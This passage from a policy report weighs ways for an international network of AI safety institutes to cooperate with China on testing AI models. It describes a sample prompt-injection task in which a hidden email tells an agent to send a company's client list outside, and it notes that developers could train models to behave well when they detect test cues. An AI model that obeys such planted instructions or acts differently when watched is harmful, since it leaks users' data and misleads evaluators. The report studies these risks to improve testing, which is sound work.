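| Network members in the group | Sample tasks, scoring rules, their own scores and records | A check on their methods from people who know the models well | Results from unreleased American models, working attacks on safeguards, private cyber and weapons tests |

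In one sample task, an agent has to arrange a business trip using the mailbox of an imaginary company. One email contains a hidden instruction to send the company's client list to an outside address. The testers want to know how often the agent obeys it.

The British and Shanghai teams each run Kimi K3 on this task 100 times. The British team reports 12 leaks and the Shanghai team reports 27. Chance alone would rarely produce this gap of 15 percentage points, which is nearly three times the standard error of the difference (about 5.5 points).

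The teams exchange their records and find that their results differ because the British counted only emails that left the mailbox, while the Shanghai team also counted attempts that the test software had blocked. When the British rescore their records by the broader rule, they find 25 leaks. The remaining gap of two points could easily be due to chance. The group then adds to its guidance that testers should report attempted and completed leaks separately.

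The benefit would be modest. The group would have improved one scoring rule and introduced some testers to one another, but it would have learned nothing about Chinese companies' unreleased models.

#### What could go wrong

The Shanghai laboratory could train its own models on the sample tasks, so the members would need to keep a separate set for real tests.

Tests of whether a model recognises that it is being tested are more sensitive. The group would probably want to discuss which details reveal that a task is a test. Testers could use that knowledge to make their tasks more realistic, but a developer could also use it to train a model to behave well whenever it noticed those details. The members could discuss the problem in general without disclosing the clues in tests they still use.

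The laboratory might also resent doing the work without a vote on the result. The members could reduce the problem by giving everyone in the group the same drafts and deadlines and listing all the contributors together. The members alone would still approve the final guidance, but the laboratory could publish its disagreements.

It would help if the members decided in advance what would count as success. They might ask whether the laboratory had shared complete records, whether any restricted material had leaked, and whether Chinese testers had started to use the guidance. Otherwise supporters would probably call any friendly meeting a success, and opponents would treat any later quarrel with China as proof of failure.

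### Britain and Singapore as go-betweens

One member could also pass information between the Network and China, so the other nine would not have to deal with Beijing directly. Britain and Singapore are the most likely candidates.

Britain has had the more direct official contact with China on AI. The two governments held a dialogue in Beijing in May 2025, co-chaired by the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department and a British Foreign Office director, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials attended from the Chinese industry ministry, which oversees CAICT, and from the British department that oversees UK AISI, so the right departments have already met. The Chinese account of the meeting covers policies, global governance and help for developing countries, but not model testing.

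Contacts between Britain and China have continued since then. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the two countries had discussed a cyber forum with a direct line for senior officials during incidents. The British government declined to comment, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and China reach out across cyber no-man's land*. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported from Beijing that in June the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, named AI among the areas where Britain was willing to expand cooperation.

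The clearest sign of interest came in early December, when Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, told the Doha Forum in Qatar that Britain and China could and must discuss the challenges of AI. She said Chinese laboratories led in developing open-weight models and their government had an important say in how to handle the risks. Britain wants a hotline and a system for reporting incidents, according to the Chinese-language service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, which includes China, in 2027. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, has promised to make AI central to that presidency, according to a statement carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer.

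But relations are poor in the area where Britain would need China's trust. In November, after Britain's cybersecurity agency warned that China was highly likely to frequently use AI for hacking by 2028, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said such claims would damage Britain's credibility in "global cooperation on AI safety governance". She wanted countries to write new rules at the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). British ministers have also looked mainly to other partners. In April, Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as the "middle powers" Britain would work with on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

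Singapore has calmer relations with Beijing. AI governance was on the agenda at its first digital policy dialogue with China in June 2024, according to *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue* (2024), from Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. One aim was to increase technical exchanges among the two countries' agencies, universities, research institutes and businesses, Digital Policy Alert notes. Singapore's AI safety institute is at a university, so it could take part in these exchanges. The governments met again in Chongqing in September 2025, according to MDDI's *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025).

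However, China's representative at both meetings was the head of the National Data Administration, which is not one of the country's main testing bodies. Singapore's contacts with Chinese scientists may be more useful. Its safety researchers have worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and Chinese scientists helped write the Singapore Consensus on research priorities. According to TechNode Global, Singapore planned to base a ministerial roundtable on that document, so it has some experience of bringing scientists' agreements to governments for discussion.

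A go-between would be most useful for short, urgent messages. If British testers found that a Chinese open-weight model could attack a common type of hospital software, a British official could tell Beijing the same day. Explaining the test would be harder, because the go-between would need another member's permission to pass on that member's method, and Chinese testers would have to send each follow-up question back through the go-between. The go-between's own questions might also reveal what other members had been working on. Britain or Singapore could avoid most of these difficulties by sharing only its own findings, but it would then hardly be acting for the Network.

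### Public guidance

Chinese testers can adopt the Network's public guidance without permission, and they have often used foreign methods before. At a Chinese standards meeting in 2025, the speaker Yang Lei said that the country's methods for testing AI had historically come from abroad, according to SESEC (2026), a project that follows Chinese standards for European organisations. He added that the AI industry had relied heavily on foreign chips and models. Chinese officials are trying to end that dependence, and they may come to want to stop relying on foreign tests too.

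Chinese authorities had begun to build their own safety benchmark by July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) says it covers concerns such as data leaks and false answers. The Network is more likely to influence such a benchmark while its designers are still making choices. Network members could publish the guidance in Chinese and ask for public comments on drafts, as NIST often does with its own drafts. CAICT could then point out mistakes or propose changes without joining the Network, and members would remain free to ignore its suggestions.

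The members could also propose their methods to ISO as standards. Adan and colleagues saw the Network as a place to build agreement before formal standard-setting begins. China would have an equal vote on any resulting standard, which would partly answer its complaint about exclusive groups. But China could also delay or weaken the text, so the members would probably want to keep using their own guidance in the meantime.

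Publishing guidance does not let the Network check whether people follow it. A Chinese laboratory could cite the Network's document, depart from it in some important way, and publish a score that looked comparable with others. The joint group on agents would help most with this problem, because its participants would see one another's records.

### Links through the UN and the official talks

A link with the UN's scientific panel would need the least trust, since the panel works from published evidence. The Network's institutes could explain their methods to all 40 panel members, two of whom are Chinese, and hear which risks the methods miss. The institutes would not learn how a Chinese team runs a test. The United States voted against the panel's appointments, so CAISI might not take part, but the British or Canadian institute could still give evidence on its own.

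The official US-China talks, by contrast, involve both governments, and an exchange on testing could bring CAISI together with CAICT. At the Brookings event, Chan recommended "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now and that work on standards and guidelines was more realistic. Such work would suit testing bodies well.

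The other nine members would not take part in the talks, though, and would learn only what Washington chose to tell them. The talks also go through trade officials, so a tariff dispute could disrupt them. The Korea Times argues that the two governments should keep AI safety separate from their economic contest and try to see each other's fears and precautions without depending on trust. A technical group in the Network would be less exposed to the trade dispute, but Beijing could still withdraw its laboratory for political reasons.

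The talks could still make the trial group possible. If the two governments agreed to let their technical institutions take part in international work on testing methods, the Shanghai laboratory would have the approval it needs from Beijing. Britain and Singapore would also have less reason to fear that an invitation would annoy Washington.
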